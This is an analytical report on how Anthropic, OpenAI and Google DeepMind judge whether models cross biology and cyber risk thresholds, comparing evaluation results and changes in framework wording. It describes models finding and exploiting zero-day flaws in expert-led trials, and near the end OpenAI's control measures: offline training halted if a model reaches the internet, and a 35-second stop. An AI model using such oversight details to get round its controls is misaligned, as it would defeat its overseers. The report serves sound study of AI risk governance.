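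## How did companies decide whether their models met the biology and cyber thresholds?

A company can judge an AI research threshold partly by watching its own staff at work. In biology and cyber, it relies on tests that only approximate the harm, because it cannot watch anyone build a biological weapon with its model or let the model attack a real power grid. The company then has to decide whether good results on those tests mean the model meets the threshold's wording. In biology, companies have mostly said they cannot tell, and have applied the safeguards anyway. In cyber, OpenAI first said the same about its model Astra, but replaced that with a definite finding 25 days later.

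### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards that it had never used before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) words the threshold for these safeguards in two ways. In the main text, the model has to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" weapons. In a footnote, it has to significantly assist them in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. The "and" in the main text requires help with the whole project, while the "or" in the footnote could mean that help with one stage is enough.

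Anthropic had plenty of evidence about Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations of the model, including virology questions and sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of these tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it "performed qualitatively differently" from anything they had tested before. The uplift trial result was also too close to Anthropic's cut-off to be reassuring.

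The word "significantly" made the threshold hard to apply. Most of this evidence compared Opus 4 with older models, whereas the threshold concerns what a person can do with the model's help. A large improvement over Sonnet 3.7 showed that Anthropic's models were getting closer to the threshold, but nobody had specified exactly where it lay. Anthropic therefore announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and was applying the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up.

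As Anthropic summarised its policy at the time, a model needed stricter safeguards if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below". That rule seems to have required Anthropic to apply the safeguards once its tests were inconclusive. Yet Anthropic also described its decision to apply them as voluntary caution that the policy "allows".

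A confused commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how the company distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. The safeguards were identical, so the distinction made no difference to users. But if Anthropic later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, it could remove the safeguards without retracting a finding.

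### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI still described its o3 model as below High in biology, BGR reported. A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for users, as its first High model in that category. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice "create severe biological harm", which it called its defined threshold.

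The framework's wording differs slightly from the system card's, because it requires the help to be "counterfactual" and sets no minimum severity for the threat. An assessor working from the system card would look for a more destructive result than the framework requires, and might not subtract what the novice could have done without the model.

It is not obvious what had changed since o3. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique from the AI Lab Watch newsletter, found that the new product performed much like o3 and other earlier models on OpenAI's tests. The product's ability to use tools may explain the decision. NTI's *Risky Business*, an analysis by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, highlights the product's ability to work with a user's own email and files. Or OpenAI may have become less willing to accept the same uncertainty. Because "meaningful" has no cut-off, a company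 can move a model across the threshold for either reason, and outsiders cannot tell which it was.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly defended the decision. He said the company could not be sure the model would enable a novice, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025). In August, OpenAI reused the sentence about definitive evidence almost word for word for GPT-5.

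### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, August to November 2025

Google DeepMind reached a similar position about two weeks after OpenAI. Its threshold at the time covered a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor", producing a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model provided uplift in "some stages of some harm journeys", which was enough to reach the alert threshold, Google's early warning. Google wrote that it needed more evaluation to determine whether the model had reached the critical level itself, and it added safeguards in the meantime.

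"Substantial increase" was hard to apply because it describes the chance of completing an attack, while the evidence concerned separate stages. Suppose an attack has five stages and tests show that a model makes three of them easy. A novice's chance of completing the attack rises greatly if those three were the only real obstacles, but not at all if the novice still cannot manage the other two, and the test results are consistent with either case.

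In September, Google replaced the wording with the current phrase about "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Google had at first been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the threshold. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that later analysis "confirmed" that it had not. The report does not specify whether that analysis used the old wording or the new one.

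This omission matters because the wording probably made a difference. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions and about as well on virology troubleshooting, yet it did not reach even the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Google DeepMind attributes this to a new framework that is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". That may well be right, since a threshold should depend on harm rather than test scores. Still, the newer model received a lower classification because the company had changed how it judged the scores.

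Google also explained how it applied the new wording. Experts compared the model's answers with what a person could already find on the web. They found that the model mainly saved time, which Google judged insufficient to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. An outside tester agreed that technically trained users might save time, but found that the model gave people with less training minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Google also used early results from an outside laboratory trial of several models, including an older Gemini. The treatment of saved time is the weak point, because the threshold does not specify a period. Saving a few weeks may be irrelevant to an attacker who has a year but decisive for one who expects to be caught within a month.

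The same report created an official category for models that, on Google's evidence, might have reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google labels these models "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. It also allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat scenarios, but does not say how large the margin is.

### The biology decisions of 2026

Anthropic still described the evidence in biology as ambiguous in February 2026, when it announced its rewritten policy. By September it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. A company can prepare if it sees its models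 approaching the threshold gradually, but tests can detect a jump between one model and the next only once a model already has the ability.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed published account of how a company turns test scores into a decision. OpenAI assumes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is the main thing holding novices back, so it uses four tests of how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. It sets an indicative threshold for each test based on how well human experts do.

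| What the test covers | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted the model as above the threshold on three of the four tests. The model passed the threshold on the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, on the cautious assumption that the model could have answered correctly but refused. OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three tests because their questions may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models.

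None of these tests involves a novice. They show that Astra can often answer better than most experts, so it could plausibly give a novice "meaningful" assistance, but they don't show whether a novice could follow the advice in a laboratory. OpenAI notes that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, it therefore gave a provisional answer, that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". But in the opening summary of the same chapter it gave a definite one, writing that it had "determined that Astra reaches" High in biology.

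To assess Astra against the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI used four newer tests of biological prediction, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect what it does. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four, by a wide margin on some and narrowly on another (0.528 against 0.600). OpenAI described three of those cut-offs as difficult to set, and a survey of 14 outside experts helped set them. The tests bear on whether a model could help an expert design a "novel threat vector", but they don't cover the other route to Critical, in which a model connected to equipment completes the whole engineering cycle by itself. OpenAI lists laboratory automation among the bottlenecks for which it is still choosing evaluations.

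### The first cyber decisions

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the industry association has named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but setting and evaluating thresholds for them "can be challenging". Google's threshold refers to "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks". To define "uplift", Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate, so the term roughly means making an attack cheaper.

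"Sufficient" still has no published figure. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, half of it in one phase, and a model cuts the cost of that phase by 80%. The attacker saves $400,000, or 40% of the total. An assessor who knew these figures would still have to decide whether 40% is sufficient.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached Google's alert threshold in cyber, but Google found that none had reached the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a site that tracks company policies, reports the same outcome for the next model. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's main test, up from four for Deep Think. On a newer, harder set of 13 challenges, it solved none from start to finish. The two results give different impressions of how close the model is to the critical level, so the decision depends on which set better represents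 a high-impact attack.

OpenAI's High threshold in cyber covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. TechInformed reported a company blog post in which one way to reach High was to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. The framework puts zero-days in its description of Critical, so someone who relied on the blog post could think that a model had to be nearly Critical before it was High.

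OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, to be very capable in cyber but below High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past cyberattacks causing severe harm had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. OpenAI chose one test for each skill and gave each test a "canary threshold", or early-warning score. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

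OpenAI acknowledged that its test of complete operations used a simulated network without the active defences of a hardened target, so it could not show that a model could beat "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI considered success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, which means that a model that fails any of them is below High. Passing all three cannot show that a model has reached the threshold. It supports at most the conclusion OpenAI drew, that it could not rule High out.

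Outside testers saw a smaller change. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to two earlier models, one of which OpenAI had placed below High for lack of consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. It scored 90% on OpenAI's own test of consistency, compared with 87% for its predecessor. Irregular called High a "conservative deployment posture". That fairly describes how OpenAI used the label, but the framework defines High by what a model can do.

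The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment required for models labeled High in cyber, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI reportedly replied that these safeguards apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it had concluded the model lacked, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

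In OpenAI's framework, the phrase appears in the column that describes the risk. The safeguards column doesn't include this condition and calls for the safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's reading is possible, because the risk explains what the safeguards are for, but the complaint follows the text more closely. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* had called the trigger for these safeguards ambiguous seven months earlier.

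### The words of the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold in cyber has two routes, and either is enough. In the first, a model with suitable tools finds flaws and builds ways to exploit them. Five expressions decide how much it must be able to do:

- A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and has therefore had zero days to fix. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw. These are the easiest terms to apply, because the maker can confirm that a flaw is new and a tester can see whether the exploit runs.
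- "All severity levels" refers to the grades that security teams give flaws, from minor to critical. Read literally, a model that found only devastating flaws would fail the test because it had missed the minor ones. OpenAI presumably means every level up to and including the worst.
- "Hardened" systems have extra protections against attack. Protection is a matter of degree, and OpenAI does not specify how much is needed or how it differs from the "reasonably hardened" targets in the High threshold.
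- "Many" has no number. The systems must also be "real-world critical systems", which could mean power stations and hospitals, or any software that a great many people depend on.
- "Without human intervention" could exclude all human involvement after the first instruction, or only expert guidance.

In the second route, the model devises and carries out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only "a high level desired goal". "Novel" and "high level" are just as open to interpretation, but OpenAI's explanation of its decision about Astra mostly follows the first route.

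### Astra, from doubt to a finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI quoted the threshold in the announcement but did not specify which part remained in doubt.

OpenAI then tested more widely and stated on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. The table shows which tests were used in place of which threshold terms.

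| Wording | What OpenAI tested | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero-day" | Searches for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | Very little |
| "All severity levels" | Whether Astra could use flaws to take over well-protected software | How it applied the phrase to lesser flaws |
| "Hardened" | The official release of the browser and a hardened version of the operating system | Whether stronger protections would have held |
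| "Many" | Those two systems, plus 22 smaller targets | How many successes are enough |
| "Real-world critical systems" | Widely used software | Industrial and hospital systems |
| "Without human intervention" | Trials in which experts could supervise but not advise | Whether a follow-up request counts |

Some of Astra's most impressive scores were weak evidence about the cyber threshold. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model builds exploits for 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. But those flaws were already known, so the test doesn't directly measure skill with zero-days, and OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of them from its training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another that it recalled. OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's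 training data ended. While working on those, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

The expert-led trials matched the threshold's wording most closely. The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and stepped in only for safety and to check results. In the operating system, Astra found several unknown flaws and produced a working exploit within 12 hours. In the browser, it succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that the test copy lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its work to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

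That request matters under a strict reading of "without human intervention", because a person noticed that the first success did not count and told the model what to do next. It seems reasonable to disregard the request, since the experts gave no technical advice and Astra would probably have succeeded if they had supplied the right copy at the start. Still, the request is easier to reconcile with OpenAI's looser paraphrase, "without a person guiding each step", than with the threshold itself.

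Whether GPT-6 Astra met the "hardened" criterion is less clear, because OpenAI's outside tester, Irregular, reached a more limited conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, and found zero-days in widely used products. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. In one success against a browser, the testers had switched off a layer of protection that ordinary users have.

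The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI's threshold requires only "hardened" systems, not fully hardened ones, and most people would consider an up-to-date browser with its usual protections hardened. Degrees of protection are also hard to rank. Irregular sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra solved 39% of the hard ones and only 30% of the medium ones.

The evidence is weakest for "many". OpenAI's experts describe two major systems. In a separate internal test, Astra broke 10 of 22 smaller targets, nearly all through zero-days, but these targets were software components of the kind that OpenAI surrounds with further defences. Including Irregular's results, Astra had succeeded against a wide range of real products, though a sceptic could still say that very few of them were both critical and hardened.

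Vague wording gives a company room to avoid finding that a threshold has been met, but OpenAI read it in the direction that required stronger safeguards, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The finding also disrupted development less than it would have in early August, when OpenAI's guideline would have called for a halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. While OpenAI's official position was only that it could not rule out Critical, it paused the work that did not meet its new security rules and let other work on Astra continue. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, declared the threshold met on 1 September, and released Astra on 3 September.

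OpenAI had probably specified enough safeguards by then to satisfy the guideline. But because of the order of events, it never had to apply the guideline to a model that it had formally called Critical and that still lacked safeguards. OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached this level, but it was still rewriting the framework when Astra did.

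### What "cannot rule out" adds to a vague threshold

A company may be unable to rule out that a model has met a threshold because it does not know what the model can do. Further testing can help in that case, but not when the reason is that the company does not know what the threshold requires.

Vague wording in a threshold widens the range of test results that leave a company unsure whether its model has met it. Suppose testers are confident that a model makes novices three to four times as likely to succeed. They can rule out a threshold set at a fivefold increase and declare one set at a doubling met. But if the threshold is "significant" help, which reasonable people might put anywhere from two to five times, they cannot rule it out however many trials they run. Companies rarely explain how much of their doubt comes from the wording, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all pointed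 to further testing as the way to settle it.

The "cannot rule out" standard is itself undefined. Almost nothing in this field can be ruled out with certainty, so an assessor has to decide how small a chance to ignore. One assessor might act on a 2% chance that a model meets the threshold, and another only on a 30% chance. Both could truthfully write that they "cannot rule out" that a model meets the threshold if the chance is 40%, but they would disagree if it is 10%. Anthropic's "sufficiently far below" and Google's safety margin leave the same choice to the assessor.

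There is a good argument for applying safeguards even when the chance that a model is dangerous is small. If safeguards have downsides equal to S and would prevent expected harm H when the model is dangerous, they are worth applying whenever the probability p of danger satisfies p × H > S, or p > S ÷ H. If H is 50 times S, any probability above 2% is enough. The company does not need to know whether the model has crossed the threshold, and waiting to find out could do much more harm than a few unnecessary refusals.

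This is essentially Barak's defence of the ChatGPT agent decision, and NTI called that classification a "significant step" that prioritised safety. Anthropic adds the practical reasons that tests take longer to interpret as models get close to a threshold, and that a company learns how to run safeguards by using them before they are strictly necessary. Astra's case also supports the argument. If OpenAI had waited for its finding before tightening security, its staff would have worked for 25 days without the tighter security on a model that turned out to be Critical.

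If halting development costs 20 times as much as the ordinary safeguards and would prevent the same harm, the probability needed to justify it rises from 2% to 40%. A company might then reasonably want stronger evidence before it stops work, but it would also have much more reason to avoid making a finding. Saying it "cannot rule out" the capability is convenient because the company can then choose some of the required measures and postpone the rest.

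Even with ordinary safeguards, provisional labels leave readers less informed. OpenAI has applied High safeguards in biology since July 2025, but readers of its system cards still cannot tell whether it believes its models can enable a novice to make a weapon. Governments, hospitals and other developers would prepare differently if the answer were yes. A provisional label also makes a prediction about danger hard to prove wrong, because it would count as caution if later trials showed no uplift and as timely action if they showed a lot.

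Deep Think is the clearest case of a company resolving its doubt with a negative finding, and the wording changed before Google announced the result. Outsiders had to take that finding on trust, as they largely do with positive ones. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credited OpenAI with unusually full disclosure about Astra, but pointed out that OpenAI had both written the Critical threshold and judged whether its own model met it.

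It may be easier to decide whether a model meets a cyber threshold than a biology threshold because testers can check much of the cyber evidence quickly and safely. They can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works, and Astra's experts had their answers within two days. Comparable evidence in biology would require a novice to make a dangerous pathogen, which no responsible company would arrange. Laboratory trials with harmless substitutes take weeks and usually test models that newer ones have since replaced. A company that waits for definitive evidence on a biology threshold may therefore never get it. If the company acts without that evidence, it may never have to explain what would count as "meaningful" or "significant" help.

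## Have later versions of the frameworks added detail or removed it?

All four companies have rewritten their frameworks at least once. Leaving aside the thresholds for AI research, they have removed more operational detail, such as numbers, dates and examples, from their published texts than they have added. The clearest exception is Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. A rewrite can also replace one undefined term with another, which may move the threshold without making it any easier to apply.

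### Rules for testing

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set numerical rules for testing models. The company had to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. A model passed only if one with six times its effective compute would probably still be below the threshold. Since the next tests were due at four times, this left a 1.5-fold margin (6 ÷ 4) in case a model improved faster than expected.

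In October 2024, Version 2.0 dropped a rule about using 1% of compute to draw out a model's full ability. It also replaced the buffer and the prespecified tests with a general argument that a model is "sufficiently far" from each threshold. The argument had to cover the likely routes to harm, the test results, how hard the testers had tried to draw out the ability, and an informal forecast of how much the model would improve before the next round. Version 2.0 set no score or margin for deciding whether a model was far enough from a threshold.

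Anthropic said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and that specific methods could become outdated. It also thought the science was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and had instead relied on observation and rough predictions.

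SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, objected that the new version was a step backwards. Anthropic's own review gives a good reason to agree. The company reported finishing its latest tests three days after the old policy's three-month deadline. Anyone can check a miss like that because the deadline is a number, which isn't possible with a term like "sufficiently far".

Anthropic's case is stronger on the buffer, because a margin that nobody can measure only looks precise. Its case for no longer naming tests is weaker, since it could have published a new list whenever the tests changed. Anthropic planned something similar in Version 2.2, from May 2025, when it intended to publish, where possible, the test results that would indicate that a model's existing safeguards were no longer enough. The current version doesn't include this plan.

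Later versions also removed a numerical definition of when a model needs full testing. Version 2.2 required it when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.4 instead requires a separate risk analysis when Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and does not define the phrase. But Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so even if it sets a high bar for "significantly", a review should be delayed by only a few months.

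Under Version 2.2, if the policy was "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic would follow the judgement of its CEO or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. In Version 3.4, the officer still makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", but the policy no longer includes the aim to clarify ambiguous wording. Anthropic has continued to clarify its wording, including in April 2026, when readers pointed out that its AI research threshold could be read in two ways.

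Google's testing rule changed in a similar way. In Version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's main training run. In Version 2.0, Google said only that it intended to test "regularly". Since Version 3.0, Google has reassessed a model when it has "meaningful new capabilities" or a "material" increase in performance.

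### Anthropic's threshold for known weapons

An appendix to Version 2.2 set the 2023 baseline for this threshold and assumed attackers had funding and up to a year. Anthropic conceded that comparisons with 2023 were hard in practice. It was also unsure how to choose a specific threshold, so it kept a confidential list of weapons-related abilities that would call for stronger safeguards and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes.

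Version 3.0 removed the appendix in February 2026. It kept "significantly help" and the example of an undergraduate degree, but dropped the baseline, the time limit and the funding. Under Version 2.2, a model that could help a graduate make a weapon, but only after three years of work, would not have counted. Under Version 3.0, the assessor has to decide whether such slow help is significant.

Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold and narrowed it with another undefined phrase, requiring that a weapon have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic wrote in the same document that it hoped its recommendations would become "increasingly specific over time", but the wording of this threshold has not changed since.

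### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has rewritten its higher weapons threshold twice since adding it in March 2025.

| Version | Who gets the help | How much help | How much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | "Moderately resourced state programs" | "Substantially uplift", with a definition | Not stated |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "Threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | "Significantly help" | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
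| 3.3 (May 2026) | A "well-resourced team", with an example | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |

Under the definition in Version 2.1, a model met the threshold if it could enable people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a "world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". An assessor would still have had to decide what counts as approximating such a team, but could have compared the two groups task by task. Version 3.0 removed this comparison and left "significantly help" in its place.

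Three months later, Version 3.3 restored a similar comparison, along with the footnotes on the team's budget and training, the number of specialists and the AI models of 2023. It also clarified that the model's help must cover the whole project, from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic said it had revised the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern".

Version 3.3 lowered the harm required to meet the threshold but probably raised the required amount of help, so it is hard to say whether the threshold as a whole became easier or harder to reach. A weapon that could cause a disaster as bad as COVID-19 now qualifies, whereas under Version 3.0 it had to be capable of causing a far worse disaster. A model that did half of a leading specialist's work might have "significantly" helped a team under Version 3.0, but it would not meet the threshold under Version 3.3 because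 the team would still need to recruit the specialist.

The rewrites also no longer cover some help to state programmes. Version 2.1 covered models that substantially accelerated a state programme's "existing processes", even if the weapon was not new. If a model now helped a government's experts make a known weapon in half the time, that help would not count towards the novel-weapons threshold. Nor would it count towards the known-weapons threshold, because the experts have far more than a basic technical background.

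### Google's weapons and cyber thresholds

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework, published between May 2024 and April 2026. The table shows how the weapons and cyber levels changed.

| Version | Weapons | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | "Significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats; a separate level for experts and novel threats | Fully automating attacks on poorly defended organisations; enabling an amateur to carry out severe attacks |
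| 2.0 (February 2025) | Significantly assisting "a low-resourced actor", with a substantial increase in ability to cause a "mass casualty event" | Drastically cutting the cost of attacks on poorly defended organisations; cutting the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more" |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" in "reference scenarios", with additional expected harm at severe scale | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks, with the same kind of harm |
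| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0, plus a tracked level for significant but less than severe harm | As in 3.0 |

In Version 2.0, Google extended the weapons level from biology to chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. It also replaced "non-expert" with "low-resourced actor", which describes a different group, since a millionaire with no scientific training is a non-expert but not low-resourced. Version 2.0 also added some detail with the phrase "mass casualty event", and a footnote gave the example of a weapon that replicates itself. But Google dropped the level for experts, whom Version 1.0 had defined as people with a "PhD or above", and later versions have not restored that level.

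Version 3.0 removed "mass casualty event" and its example. The term was vague about numbers, but most people would recognise such an event. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described the new definitions as "sharpened". That may well be true for assessors inside Google, because a written scenario that describes an attacker and the steps of an attack would tell them much more than "low-resourced actor" does. But Google has not published its reference scenarios, so outsiders have less to go on than before.

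The loss of detail was greater in cyber. Version 2.0 required at least a tenfold reduction in an attack's cost compared with the AI tools of 2024, so an attack that cost $500,000 with those tools had to cost $50,000 or less. Google also gave examples of a high-impact attack, such as disrupting the key systems of an organisation with strong security. Version 3.0 replaced the tenfold reduction with "sufficient uplift" and removed the examples.

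Google changed the baseline at the same time, from the AI tools of 2024 to a world without generative AI, which makes any model look more dangerous. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without generative AI, $500,000 with the tools of 2024 and $80,000 with a new model. The new model cuts the cost by a factor of 12.5 compared with no generative AI, but only 6.25 compared with the 2024 tools. If Google had kept the tenfold figure, this model would have met the threshold only with the new baseline. But Google also dropped the figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold is now stricter or looser.

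Version 3.0 also removed the separate level for attacks on poorly defended organisations. This fits Google's aim of focusing on the worst threats, since an attack on one small business is not a severe harm. But a model that made such attacks very cheap could be used against thousands of businesses. Version 2.0 would have covered such a model, while under Version 3.0 an assessor would have to decide whether the attacks count as "high impact" and whether their combined harm is severe.

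Anthropic removed the cyber entry from its framework. Version 2.2 listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive cyberattacks as something to investigate, though it set no cyber threshold. Neither the threshold table in Version 3.0 nor the current one mentions cyberattacks.

### What Google's glossary defines

Google added a glossary in Version 3.1, and some of its entries would help an assessor. For example, it defines a "high-risk" internal deployment, such as using a model to build internal security infrastructure or automate AI research, as one that could enable a severe threat. It also explains the different assessments and their order. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI staff member, describes the risk management process as easier to understand than in earlier versions.

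Other entries mostly repeat the word they define. Google defines a "material capability increase" as "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in model performance" that it believes could "materially undermine" its reasons for accepting a model's risk. The only guidance for an assessor is the example of a new version reaching a critical level that the previous version had not reached. Google sets its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, but does not say by how much.

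The glossary doesn't define most of the terms that determine whether a model has reached a weapons or cyber level, including "uplift", "reference scenarios", "sufficient", "high impact", and the words describing the actors and the scale of harm. An assessor can use it to look up what Google does after a model reaches a critical level, but not how to tell whether the model has reached it.

Version 3.1 also gives Google more freedom to change its alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, Google may respond by updating the threshold, provided that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level. This makes sense if a test has become too easy to be informative. But readers who learn that a new model is below the threshold also need to know whether Google has changed the threshold since the last model.

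### OpenAI's move from four levels to two

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk. Low meant that a risk was not yet a significant problem, and critical was the maximum level of concern. In a passage that METR quotes, OpenAI argued that "monitoring gradations of risk" would help it get ahead of growing threats and choose more tailored safeguards.

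In April 2025, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from its framework and kept only High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described the change as a way to "streamline" the levels into two clear thresholds, each tied to specific commitments. That is a fair reason, because a level that doesn't change how a company treats a model is of limited use to an assessor. But outsiders lost some early warning, since they could previously see a model rise from Low to Medium before it became dangerous enough to be High. By contrast, Google added tracked levels below its critical ones a year later.

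In OpenAI's beta framework, the High level for weapons gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of "basic training". The 2025 text refers to a "basic relevant technical background" and gives no example. But OpenAI's general definition of the harm it wants to prevent became more exact, changing from the severe harm or death of "many individuals" to that of thousands.

The new High threshold for cyber depends heavily on the word "automating". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this threshold "pretty vague" and warned that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. For example, a model could let five hackers do the work of fifty while they still directed every step. The threshold might cover such a model, because it refers more generally to removing "existing bottlenecks", but an assessor who looked only for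 automation would miss it.

OpenAI also removed persuasion as a category, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It planned to handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that many problems of persuasion call for a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI.

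Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion, which described content persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief. His objection is strong at that level, since someone with such a model could presumably cause severe harm in many ways, but it is weaker for a model only as persuasive as a good advertisement. Five months after OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, Google added an exploratory level for "harmful manipulation" in high-stakes settings.

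### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

When OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance in May 2026, it still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Less than three months later, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds "imagined" in the document, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

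On 18 November, OpenAI published more detail about its safeguards at three stages (research, internal use and external release), according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, the company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

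An outsider with access could test the 35-second figure with a stopwatch. But the figure helps only once OpenAI has decided that a model needs such safeguards, and the wording that governs that decision has not changed. A separate OpenAI proposal for shared industry checks also leaves the exact threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The proposal does suggest that a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text could help, alongside other tests.

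### Meta's two levels

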